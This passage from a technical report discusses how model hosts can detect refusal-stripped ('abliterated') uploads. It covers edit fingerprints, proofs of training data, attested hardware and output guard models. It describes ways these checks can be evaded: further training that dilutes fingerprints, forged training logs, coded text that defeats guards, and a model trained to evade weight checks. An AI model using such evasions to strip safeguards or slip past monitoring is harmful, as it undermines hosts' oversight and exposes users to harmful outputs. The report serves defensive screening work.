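Suppose someone applies the edit at full strength and also trains the model on something unrelated, which adds [[0, 0], [1, 2]]. This addition is the same size as D and orthogonal to it (⟨D, addition⟩ = 0). The total change is X = [[−2, −1], [1, 2]], with a size of 3.16. Since ⟨D, X⟩ = 5, the cosine drops to 5 / (2.24 × 3.16) = 0.71, even though the whole safety-removing edit is still there.

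A more useful measure in this case is the share of the listed edit that the upload contains:

share = ⟨D, X⟩ / ‖D‖²

| Upload | Cosine | Share of the listed edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the edit | 1 | 1 |
| Half-strength copy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full edit plus an unrelated change of equal size | 0.71 | 1 |
| Full edit plus an unrelated change three times as large | 0.32 | 1 |
| Full edit plus an unrelated change ten times as large | 0.10 | 1 |

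If the insurer trained a stripped model on 12,000 letters, that training might well change the weights more than the abliteration did. The cosine could then be too low to notice, but the share would stay near 1 unless the training undid part of the abliteration.

A large harmless change can also overlap with a listed edit by chance. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a random change ten times as large as D would typically give a share of about ±0.002. Real training isn't random, so the host should measure the overlap on harmless models before setting a threshold.

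Subtracting the wrong reference model can cause false matches. Suppose the maintainer calculated D by subtracting the pretrained version of a model instead of the chat version, and the host does the same with its uploads. Every difference would then include the developer's chat training, which could be much larger than any customer's change. The insurer's legitimate fine-tune might match a stripped model almost perfectly. Each entry should therefore name the exact release the maintainer subtracted, and the host should subtract the same one.

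Adapters are easier to compare because the host supplies the base model and can read ΔW directly. The host also doesn't have to build the full matrices. For adapters B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, it can calculate B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ, multiply their matching entries and add up the results to get ⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩, then multiply by the two adapters' scales. At rank 16, B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ have only 256 entries each. This comparison finds a copied adapter even if someone has changed its scale or rescaled B and A.

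Merging an adapter can wipe out most of its edit. Abliterlitics studied two rank-2 adapters whose changes were about a tenth of the smallest step that the model's number format could record. When their maker merged them into the base model in that format, most weights rounded back to their original values. The merged files should behave almost like the official model, so little harm would result if the list missed them. But loading an adapter separately preserves its full edit. With one of the two loaded this way, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the official model. The list should therefore store the change from the adapter itself, not from the merged file.

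### How many uploads would match?

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 altered versions of a smaller Google model. Two versions published under different names are bit-for-bit identical, so a list containing the array hashes of one would catch the other. Another pair has a cosine similarity of 0.99999 across the 345 arrays they changed, so comparing their edits would match them, although hashes would not.

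The host can't use a simpler fingerprint, such as the list of changed arrays. Two of the 23 versions had changes in the same 381 arrays, but one complied with 72% of harmful requests and the other with 30.8%, the same rate as the official model.

A list helps much less with new edits. The ten abliterated versions of Gemma 4 12B had cosine similarities near zero with one another, so listing one would not have caught the other nine. Their makers were all trying to remove the same behaviour, but they used different methods, edited different layers, and may have targeted different refusal directions. For such models, a host needs the tests for removed refusals, which check for signs of any removal rather than a particular one.

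A short list of fingerprints could still be useful if people mostly upload what they download. One altered version of Gemma 4 E4B had 796,331 downloads, more than 14 times as many as the next, even though it scored 21 percentage points below the official version on a set of school mathematics problems. A host with that version on its list would recognize the copy a casual user is most likely to have.

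### Keeping up with new models

10a Labs counted models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. For most of that period, about 89 originals appeared each month. In November 2025, a new tool reduced the work of removing refusals to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month, or 11 a day. At that rate, a list updated weekly would be missing nearly 80 originals by the end of each week.

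10a Labs found that one account published stripped versions of 72 model families in 79 days, but it didn't measure how soon such versions follow a base model's release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten base models and found that other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of them. The researchers then released five of their own for the tenth, OLMo 2 32B.

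The counts are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories and didn't check its accuracy against human judgement. The lab searched only Hugging Face for models, so it missed private files and other hubs. It also counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so the counts may include duplicates.

A list of edits would need far fewer entries than a list of file hashes. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 compressed copies, 22% of all the copies 10a Labs counted. Each copy should still contain its original's edit, so 192 entries might cover them all.

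Compression might hide some of these edits. In the version of Gemma 4 12B with only 12 changed arrays, the edit averaged about 2% of the size of each array. Four-bit storage allows only 16 values for a weight within each group, so the rounding error could be larger than the edit. The cosine would then fall, but the share should change little if the rounding errors are mostly unrelated to the edit. The maintainer should test this on real copies before relying on it.

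Takedowns do less to reduce the supply. An account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies remained elsewhere. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so action against a few accounts could slow new copying. It wouldn't remove files that people already have, but an edit fingerprint would still match those files if the maintainer had computed it while the original was available.

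The maintainer should also test each model before listing it. Running 400 harmful requests through one version of Gemma 4 12B took Abliterlitics about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, testing 338 new models would take about two weeks. Larger models would take longer, but the computing cost is small for a group of hosts, and handling disputes would probably cost more.

### Who could maintain a shared list?

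Hugging Face is well placed to collect the fingerprints, because most of the models and copies that 10a Labs counted pass through it. It could compute a fingerprint at upload and keep it even if the owner later deleted the files. But it already lets people publish thousands of these models, so it may not want to label them for other companies to block. Developers such as Google could list edits of their own models, though an independent organization could more easily cover all developers and handle complaints fairly. The Internet Watch Foundation maintains a similar list for known child abuse images, with hashes that companies can check files against.

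Some companies would have no reason to join. Venice.ai, which sells access to models, paid for a customized Mistral model that rarely refuses. It also sells other uncensored models.

The maintainer should not publish the edits themselves, because anyone could add a listed edit to the official model and get a stripped one. Xu and Sheng shorten their own fingerprints with SimHash, which would also work for edits. The maintainer picks 512 random directions and records one bit for each, depending on whether the edit points along or against it. Two edits with a cosine similarity of 0.71 should agree on about 384 of the 512 bits, while unrelated edits should agree on about 256. At 64 bytes each, the codes for all 3,471 originals would take up 222 KB.

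These short codes work less well when a customer has trained the model much further. If the cosine between the two edits is 0.10, they should agree on about 272 bits, which is hard to tell from chance. The maintainer could keep the full edits private and let hosts send suspicious changes for a more precise comparison, but customers might object to the host sharing their weights.

None of the six hosts compared earlier mentions a list of blocked models in its import instructions. Xu and Sheng propose that platforms keep a registry of refusal fingerprints for approved models and their licensed derivatives. They haven't tested their fingerprint against someone trying to evade it.

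### Appeals

A blocklist based on model descriptions would include some models whose refusals are intact. One of the Gemma 4 E4B versions is described as uncensored, but it complied with 123 of 400 harmful requests, exactly as many as the official model.

An edit match could also flag a model that has since been made safe to use. Hurtado retrained an abliterated model to refuse again, but it still carried the trace of the edit. The host should therefore hold a matching upload for review and run its short behavioural test before deciding.

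When a host flags an upload, it should tell the customer which published model the upload matched and how much of the listed edit the upload contains. The insurer might reply that it downloaded the model without knowing that anyone had altered it. If the entry is wrong, the maintainer should correct it for every host. Otherwise, each host should decide whether to allow the model, since hosts have different customers and rules.

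Some customers will have good reasons for using a listed model. One of the rank-2 adapters for Gemma 4 12B raised the number of cybercrime requests the model answered from 7 to 24 out of 67, but barely changed its refusals in most other areas. A company that tests its clients' security might want such an adapter. Outsiders often can't tell what a model is being used for. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications built around uncensored models and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had either legitimate or harmful uses.

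The base model's licence may also affect the decision. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Google's policy for Gemma forbids attempts to get around safety filters, while the Apache 2.0 licence allows people to redistribute stripped versions of a model. The researchers withheld their stripped versions of Gemma 2 27B because they couldn't establish that Google's terms allowed sharing them. A host could therefore have grounds under Google's terms to reject a stripped Gemma model, but would need its own rule to reject a similarly edited model licensed under Apache 2.0.

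## Can a customer prove which data produced the weights?

A customer could probably come close to proving which data produced a new LoRA adapter by training it inside secure hardware that signs a record of the data and code used. A cryptographic proof would require less trust, but in one detailed set of measurements it took several minutes per training example. The customer has to prepare for either method before training starts, so neither helps with weights that already exist.

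### The exact claim

Write W₀ for the base model's weights, D for the dataset and P for the training program, including its settings and random seed. The customer claims that

uploaded weights = P(W₀, D)

and that nothing else went into them. The host needs to pin down all three. If it leaves W₀ open, the insurer could start from a safety-stripped model and then honestly train it on harmless letters. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, has the same worry about a developer who starts from weights trained on a private dataset. If the host leaves P open, the program could carry harmful examples in its own code.

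The hardest thing to prove is that the customer used no other data. The insurer could prove that it used all 12,000 letters and still have added ten harmful examples. Some methods plant marks in the data that later show up in the model's behaviour, which is evidence that the customer used the data. But *OVIG* (2026) warns that checks of this kind, which look only at the finished model, can miss departures from the agreed training.

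The host also can't establish which data was used by testing whether the trained model remembers a given example. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a record was in the training data. The customer therefore has to collect the evidence during training.

### Replaying part of the training

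*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log from which someone else can repeat the work. According to *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the log holds intermediate weights, a record of which examples produced each of them, signatures of those examples, and the training settings. To check a segment, the host loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved weights. It accepts the segment if

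d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are the saved weights, xᵢ is the data used between them, g is the training procedure, and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is needed because the same training produces slightly different weights on different hardware.

Suppose the insurer divides its run into ten segments and the host replays two, chosen at random. If one segment is false, the host has a 2/10, or 20%, chance of finding it. If three are false, the host misses all of them with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%, so it finds at least one 53% of the time. The host could replay all ten, but it would then have to repeat the whole training run and would see every letter. Replaying two still shows it about a fifth of the letters.

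The host might do better by replaying the segments in which the weights changed most. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* mentions this rule but adds that no selection method yet has a formal security guarantee. A customer who knew the rule could try to keep the harmful changes small.

Proof-of-learning was designed mainly to settle who owns a model and to check work sent to other machines. It is therefore meant to make forging a log more expensive than honest training, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains. That would discourage someone who stole a model to avoid the cost of training one. It does much less to discourage a customer who wants to hide ten training examples, because a LoRA run is cheap and the customer may be willing to pay for it twice.

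A customer may also be able to log data it didn't train on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to replace some training examples in the log with others that produce almost identical updates. The false log passes verification if the updates differ by less than ε. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed scale and resistance to attack as unsolved problems for proof-of-learning.

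In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that requires less computation, known as proof-of-training-data. It relies on a language model's tendency to fit examples unusually well for a short time after seeing them. A checkpoint should therefore show traces of the data that the trainer says came just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that the declared data can leave all the expected traces even if the trainer also used undeclared data. In their tests, the check could not reliably detect these additions, which are what a host most needs to find.

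Liu and Sharma's own system records every update during training. For each one, it hashes the batch of data, takes a short summary of the weights before and after, and adds the hash and summaries to a chain of signed records. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The system also replays randomly chosen updates immediately on the trainer's machine, which avoids storing a long series of full checkpoints.

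The software makes the summary by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the result. Any change that leaves the summary intact has to be spread over many weights, so a cheat can't edit just a few of them between updates without being detected. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently while keeping its summary the same, but the software detected every meaningful change.

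The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters. Recording its training and replaying 1% of the updates increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that replay rate, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

Those tests used full training runs, though, and fine-tuning is much shorter. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a customer who hides harmful examples in ten updates has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of escaping detection. A 95% chance of catching the customer would require 299 bad updates, but one pass through the insurer's data, at 64 letters per update, takes only 188 updates. A host should therefore ask for a much higher replay rate. Replaying 26% of updates would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad ones, for about a quarter more computation.

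The recording program runs on the customer's own machine, which is a more serious weakness. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the customer can't reverse-engineer or imitate it, but a determined customer has plenty of time to try. The host could reduce this risk by requiring the program to run on secure hardware.

The records let anyone check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data without receiving the rest of it. To screen the data, a host could compare the records with a list of known harmful passages, although a reworded passage would not match.

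### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes the version for training, in which the customer proves that it trained the model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about the model or the data. A commitment is a short code, much like a hash, that ties the customer to one dataset without disclosing it.

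In each training update, the model makes predictions, and the program calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, then adjusts the adapter's matrices A and B. Most of this is matrix multiplication. The prover rewrites each multiplication as an equation between polynomials, and the verifier checks the equation at a random point. If the product is wrong, the two sides almost never agree there, so this quick check is nearly as reliable as repeating the multiplication. For functions that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the prover shows that its values appear in a public table.

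*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a proof for LoRA and tests it on six models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the least and most resource-intensive cases for one update on one training example.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Making the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Making the proof | 122 s | 249 s |
| Checking the proof | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

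If every update needed the same proving time and storage, the insurer would need about 39 days on one GPU to prove a single pass through its letters, one letter at a time, with the 3B model, and about 112 days with OPT 13B. The commitments for the 3B model would fill 1.6 TB. The insurer could prove many updates at once on rented GPUs, but it would still pay for the same total computing time.

Akgül and colleagues report a much faster system, which took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update at LoRA ranks 8 and 16. It combines the proofs for all the updates into one of about 4 to 6 MB. With their batches of 64 examples, the insurer could prove one pass in 53 to 98 minutes, several hundred times faster than Liao and colleagues' figures imply. The two results are hard to compare because Akgül and colleagues' list of fine-tuning settings includes ranks, batch size and learning schedule but no base model.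 A host should wait for someone else to reproduce the faster result before relying on it.

In *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues still judged that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. One earlier system in their comparison needed 882 seconds to prove a single update to an image network with 10 million parameters. Their own system instead proves that a hidden model achieves a certain score on test questions that an auditor chose after the trainer had committed to the weights. They estimate that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds. Such a proof is useful to an auditor who can't see the weights, but a host already has them and can run the test itself.

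A customer could provide a perfect proof of training and still hide a harmful dataset, because the proof shows that the customer used the committed data correctly, and the customer chooses what to commit to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* explicitly excludes forged or freely chosen datasets from its threat model. To address this, a trusted organization could approve the data first. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an authenticated dataset in this way, but it doesn't check how the customer trained the model, so it supports a weaker claim than the one the host wants.

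### Training inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The host can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check that the customer ran the approved training program on a genuine chip.

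The isolated area now extends to GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor and the GPU each produce an attestation. The GPU releases the session keys only after both attestations pass, and the hardware encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU.

To connect the weights to the data, the program has to put both into one signed record. *GOAT* (2020) gives a simple format:

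SHA256( SHA256(weights) ‖ version ‖ SHA256(dataset) ‖ customer's key )

SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining values end to end.

This record rules out other data only if the approved program accepts the committed dataset, the base model and the settings, and refuses everything else, including anything from the network. Akgül and colleagues object that secure hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a customer used. That is true if the attestation covers only the code, but it is less of a problem if a well-written program also signs the hash of everything it read.

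Secure hardware seems to slow a model very little when it answers prompts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the extra time at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The slowdown for LoRA training is unclear, but it may also be modest when the model fits on one GPU, since there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt.

Customers with older GPUs have more difficulty proving which data they used. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside a secure processor is often impractical. The paper's design leaves the heavy calculation to an ordinary GPU and has the secure processor repeat a random part of it. The host then has the same sampling problem as with replay.

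The host also has to trust the chip maker and the training program's developers, and to trust that the isolation works. A customer who owns the machine can take their time attacking it physically. A host could require the customer to rent the hardware from an independent cloud company, which has no reason to help the customer cheat.

### Signatures and provenance records

Signing is much easier to adopt. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released its tool for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who published the model and that no file has changed since it was signed.

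*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works for models of any size. Hashing takes most of the time, but it is quick for an adapter. The signed list can include the dataset, but the signature then proves only that the publisher listed the dataset and the weights together. The insurer could sign an adapter trained on phishing emails alongside a folder of claims letters, and the signature would be valid. When the specification came out, details such as the sources of training data were still a planned addition.

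Companies can also record a model's history in CycloneDX or SPDX, two formats for listing what a product is made from. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that neither format cryptographically verifies the history, so its reliability depends on the person who entered it.

A host can still use a developer's signature to establish a trusted reference for the base model, and a publisher's signature to check that a new revision of an adapter comes from the same publisher as the old one. A signature also makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement.

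| Method | What it can prove | What the host learns about the data | Largest model and latest cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The updates probably came from the declared data | Everything in the replayed segments; only hashes with Liu and Sharma's system | 2.02B parameters, full training: up to 19% more time | A small sample can miss a few bad updates |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Every proved update was correct | Only the commitment | 13B, LoRA: about 13 minutes for one example | The committed dataset may be harmful |
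| Attested hardware | The approved program used the recorded data | Only the hash | 70B, answering prompts: near zero; LoRA training unclear | The host must trust the hardware and the program |
| Signature | Who published the files, and that they are unchanged | Whatever the publisher chooses to state | Any size: time to hash the files | The stated data may be false |

### A possible intake protocol

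Attested hardware is the most practical of these ways to prove where an adapter came from, and the host can also use it for screening. Suppose the insurer wants to keep its letters private and train on rented machines.

The insurer commits to the dataset by hashing each letter, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one code is left, which it sends to the host. The insurer can later prove that a particular letter was in the set by revealing that letter and about 14 hashes. It also declares the exact base model, training program and settings, so it can't adjust them later to suit the result.

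Akgül and colleagues attach each example's source, licence and category to its entry. The customer can then prove that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum share of medical examples, without revealing which examples it used. The proof depends on accurate labels. If the insurer labels a phishing email as a claims letter, the proof will count it as one.

**The host can screen the data without seeing it.** The host writes a screening program and the insurer inspects it. The insurer rents a secure machine, checks its attestation and sends it the key that decrypts the letters. The program confirms that the letters match the commitment and runs the host's content filter on them. If they pass, it signs a statement that this dataset passed this version of the filter. The host learns only the result. If the data fails, the program can report to the insurer which letters caused the failure.

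If the adapter later misbehaves, the host can still ask the insurer for the letters and check them against the commitment. The insurer might refuse, but it couldn't substitute a cleaner set without failing the check.

In attested training, the approved program loads the base model, checks it against the official release and trains on the screened letters. It then signs one record containing the hashes of the base model, dataset, settings and finished adapter. If the insurer later edits the adapter to remove refusals, its hash will no longer match the one in the record.

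For many customers, it would be simpler to use the host's own training service in a secure machine. Training elsewhere makes sense if a customer needs an unusual training method, already has suitable hardware or wants to use the same adapter with several hosts.

The host has to make sure the model answering customers is the one in the record. Checking the file's hash is not quite enough, because software often checks a file and then opens it again to load it, and someone could replace the file in between.

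*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* tested this gap on real Intel secure hardware. The researchers replaced the base model's weights just after the check. When the software reopened the file, all 180 answers changed. When it loaded the bytes it had checked and kept in memory, all 180 stayed the same. Storing the files where nobody could write to them also solved the problem.

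A correct adapter file has no effect if the software ignores it, so the researchers compared answers with the adapter on, off, and loaded at zero strength. Turning it on changed the answer in all 144 comparisons, and the other two settings always gave identical answers. The system also rejected an altered version of the serving program before anyone sent it a prompt or a key.

The protected service was 0.94% slower than running the model directly. Both speeds were measured inside the secure environment, so this figure leaves out any slowdown from the environment itself. The test used one rank-16 adapter on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, running on a CPU without a GPU. A host with hundreds of adapters would also need to match each request to the right record, which the paper leaves to future work.

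This design hides the adapter from the company running the machine, so a host that copied it would have to run its scans inside the secure environment or adopt only the check on loaded bytes. The cloud machine also reported that its security software was out of date. A strict policy rejected it, and the researchers had to allow the outdated status to run their experiments. A host would need to decide in advance whether to make the same exception.

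### What would remain unproved

A complete record would show where the weights came from. The host would still need to test whether the finished model behaves safely, because training on a dataset that passes every filter can weaken a model's refusals.

The record would, however, rule out some easy ways of cheating. A customer who downloads a safety-stripped model can't produce a valid record for it, because the approved program never made those weights. If the customer fine-tunes the stripped model, the base model's hash in the record reveals this. A host that required such records would catch new stripped models as well as those on a blocklist.

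Requiring an attested training record would also exclude most adapters now shared, because their makers kept no such record and can't create one afterwards. Lineage tests can often identify the base model of older weights, but they can't recover the dataset. A customer who still has the data can retrain the adapter under attestation, which costs little for LoRA. The new weights will probably differ slightly, so the customer should repeat its own quality tests. Someone who downloaded an adapter from a stranger usually can't retrain it.

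None of the six hosts compared earlier lists a proof of training, or a signed record of the data, among its import requirements, and it is unconfirmed whether any host accepts such a proof. A customer who produced one today would probably have to negotiate individually with the host over how much to rely on it.

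## Can output moderation replace checks on the weights?

Output moderation can replace some checks on the weights. A host can limit the damage from a safety-stripped model by classifying all of an account's traffic and suspending the account if it keeps producing harmful answers. But moderation is a poor substitute when one harmful output does serious damage or when the host can't see the traffic. The most balanced guard in a recent independent test missed about one in ten harmful answers.

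### Where moderation sits

If someone asks the insurer's model for a phishing email, a filter on prompts can block the request before the model runs. A filter on replies runs after the model answers, so it has nothing to block if the model refuses. The host can also look at the whole account, for example by counting how often the filters flag its traffic.

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, used Microsoft's production service, Azure AI Content Safety, to compare filtering prompts, replies or both. They tested it on 1,250 conversations with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, most of them about sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm. People judged every reply. In the table, a useful reply is one that reached the user, was harmless and addressed the request.

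| Filter on | Conversations blocked | Harmful replies shown | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 46 | 94.0% |
| Replies | 120 | 30 | 85.7% |
| Prompts | 622 | 16 | 47.8% |
| Both | 651 | 12 | 45.8% |

Filtering prompts stopped more harmful replies than filtering only replies did, but it blocked half of the conversations. Nearly all the blocked prompts were harmful, though the models would usually have answered them safely. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is also why filtering only replies worked well here. A model stripped of its safety training would not answer most harmful prompts safely, so a host that relies on moderation for imported models has more reason to filter prompts as well.

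### How a guard classifies text

A guard model is usually a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes three labels a guard can give an exchange: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the model complied or refused. With the first and third labels, a host can measure how often an uploaded model complies with harmful requests from real users. This is similar to the short test before deployment, but the host doesn't have to write the questions.

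Guards produce their verdicts in different ways. According to *AERIC* (2026), WildGuard outputs its verdict as text, which software then converts into a decision. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a reply breaks each of four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. The test used the highest of these probabilities as ShieldGemma's score. Some guards generate written reasoning before the verdict, while others classify the whole exchange in a single pass.

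A guard that waits for the complete reply can judge it in context, but the host must hold the text back until the check is done. A streaming guard checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway, though the user may already have read the beginning. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a streaming guard that labels a reply unsafe if its rule is met at any token, so a 500-token reply gives it 500 chances to raise a false alarm.

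A guard also needs a definition of harm. Many have fixed categories, while some, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, apply a policy that the host writes. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tested guards against the detailed rules of Roblox, a games company. Some that did well on general benchmarks scored below 30 out of 100. The makers of a competing guard ran the test, but a host whose rules differ from a guard's categories will probably still get less accurate results.

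### How well do guards perform?

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 5,000 exchanges in English and Chinese. The replies came from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and an abliterated version of each. Three large language models voted on whether each text was harmful, and people reviewed the cases where those models couldn't quote evidence for their label.

The table gives F1 scores for seven of the guards. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The middle column of scores is for the reasoning that these models write before their final reply.

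| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Final replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |

These scores make the guards look better than they are. Since 45% of the final replies were harmful, a guard that flagged every reply would score 62, about the same as Llama Guard 4 and better than ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 4 lets too much harmful text through, while ShieldGemma flags too much harmless text.

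The larger YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of harmful final replies and wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. Wu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the abliterated models, but those models presumably wrote most of the harmful replies, since the official versions refuse more often. The miss rate is therefore probably a fair guide to how often this guard misses harmful text from abliterated models.

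The guards did worst at moderating models' reasoning. A model may describe how to do something dangerous in its reasoning and then refuse in its final reply. If the host shows users the reasoning, it has to moderate that text too.

Coded text is a serious weakness of output moderation. YuFeng-XGuard's score on final replies fell from 86.1 to 35.2 when Wu and colleagues counted only exchanges with requests in a cipher or another encoding. Some of the malicious models that Egler and colleagues tested read and wrote coded text, so a guard could miss answers that a person with the key could read at once.

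Guards may also do worse on unfamiliar requests than their published scores suggest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. The accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. The guards may have been trained on the public prompts, which could explain the drops.

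Accuracy also varies by subject. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guards on financial, medical and legal text, which is close to what the insurer's model writes. Overall scores ranged from under 1 out of 100 for OpenAI's moderation tool to over 80 for the best existing guard. The paper also introduces its own guard, so the test may favour its approach. Even so, a host would do well to test a guard on its customers' subjects before relying on it.

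### False alarms in ordinary traffic

*Exstill* (2026), which also presents its own competing guards, reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless test items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. At rates like these, a busy host could not review its flags. If 100 of 10,000 replies were harmful, a host using YuFeng-XGuard would get 89 correct flags and about 1,460 false ones, based on the error rates in Wu and colleagues' test.

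Ordinary traffic is much easier to classify than these benchmarks, which contain many harmless texts on sensitive subjects. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of a Microsoft product's traffic. A filter that checked only the replies blocked 172 of them, about 0.11%, and roughly 140 of those were responses to harmless prompts. At that rate, the insurer would lose about one reply in a thousand, but most of the blocked replies would still be to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

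These figures depend on automatic labels because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations. The filter with the low false positive rate also caught only 16 of the 46 harmful replies in the 1,250 test conversations.

A host can rewrite flagged replies instead of blocking them, which can save useful replies that were flagged by mistake. Hu and colleagues also tested this approach, using a second model to rewrite each flagged reply and the same filter to check the new version. This raised the share of useful replies from 85.7% to 95.0%, and the same 30 harmful replies got through. Some rewritten replies on subjects close to self-harm lost the crisis helpline information from the original, so a host should check what its rewriting removes.

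### 1,000 harmful requests

Suppose an account sends 1,000 harmful requests. The base model refuses 95% of them and the stripped model refuses 5%. A guard catches 90% of the harmful answers from either model.

| | Base model | Stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 950 | 50 |
| Answered | 50 | 950 |
| Answers the guard flags | 45 | 855 |
| Harmful answers that pass | 5 | 95 |

The stripped model gets 19 times as many harmful answers past the guard because it answers 19 times as many harmful requests. A better guard reduces the number for both models but not the ratio between them. To let through only five of the stripped model's harmful answers, the guard would have to catch 99.5% of them.

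The stripped model also triggers 855 flags instead of 45, so its account is much easier to notice. The guard catches nine harmful answers for every one it misses. If the host suspends an account as soon as the guard has correctly flagged 20 answers, about 2.2 harmful answers get through first on average, whichever model the account uses. The stripped model reaches its 20th flag after about 23 requests, and the base model after about 444.

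If suspension is quick, the total harm therefore depends on the guard and no longer on the model's refusals. This is the best argument for letting moderation replace checks on the weights. But the guard has to be good. If it caught only 35% of harmful answers, about the share Microsoft's filter caught in the 1,250 conversations, around 37 would get through before the 20th flag.

The calculation assumes that the guard's errors are independent of the model's. But the requests that get past a well-trained model may be the disguised ones, which are also harder for a guard. Suppose the guard catches 60% of the answers to the 50 requests that get past the base model, and 95% of the answers to the other 900 that the stripped model accepts. Then 20 harmful answers get through from the base model and 65 from the stripped one, only about three times as many.

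The guard's errors can also be correlated within an account. If a customer wants only one kind of harmful content and the guard never recognizes it, all 950 answers pass without a flag. The guard may also be less reliable on a customized model's writing than on the text it was trained to judge. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) cites research in which guards became miscalibrated and overconfident when the model writing the replies changed.

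Honest customers also get flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an account that sends 100,000 harmless requests gets about 100 flags. A host with a fixed limit of 20 flags would suspend that account, so the host should look at the share of traffic flagged and have a person review the evidence before suspending a customer. More harmful answers may get through during the review, so the host could slow the account down or hold flagged replies until it is finished.

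### The case for relying on moderation

Output moderation responds to how people use a model. A novelist might work for months with a model whose refusals have been removed and never ask it for anything dangerous. A check on the weights would still flag that model, but output moderation would flag few of its responses.

Output moderation also works regardless of how the model became harmful. The customer may have trained it on bad data, edited out its refusals, combined two adapters or changed the chat template, but the guard checks the output text the same way in each case. The host needs no trusted reference and no separate detector for each base model and rank. When Hurtado gave 20 harmful requests to the model trained to evade the weight and activation checks, a guard classified every answer as unsafe.

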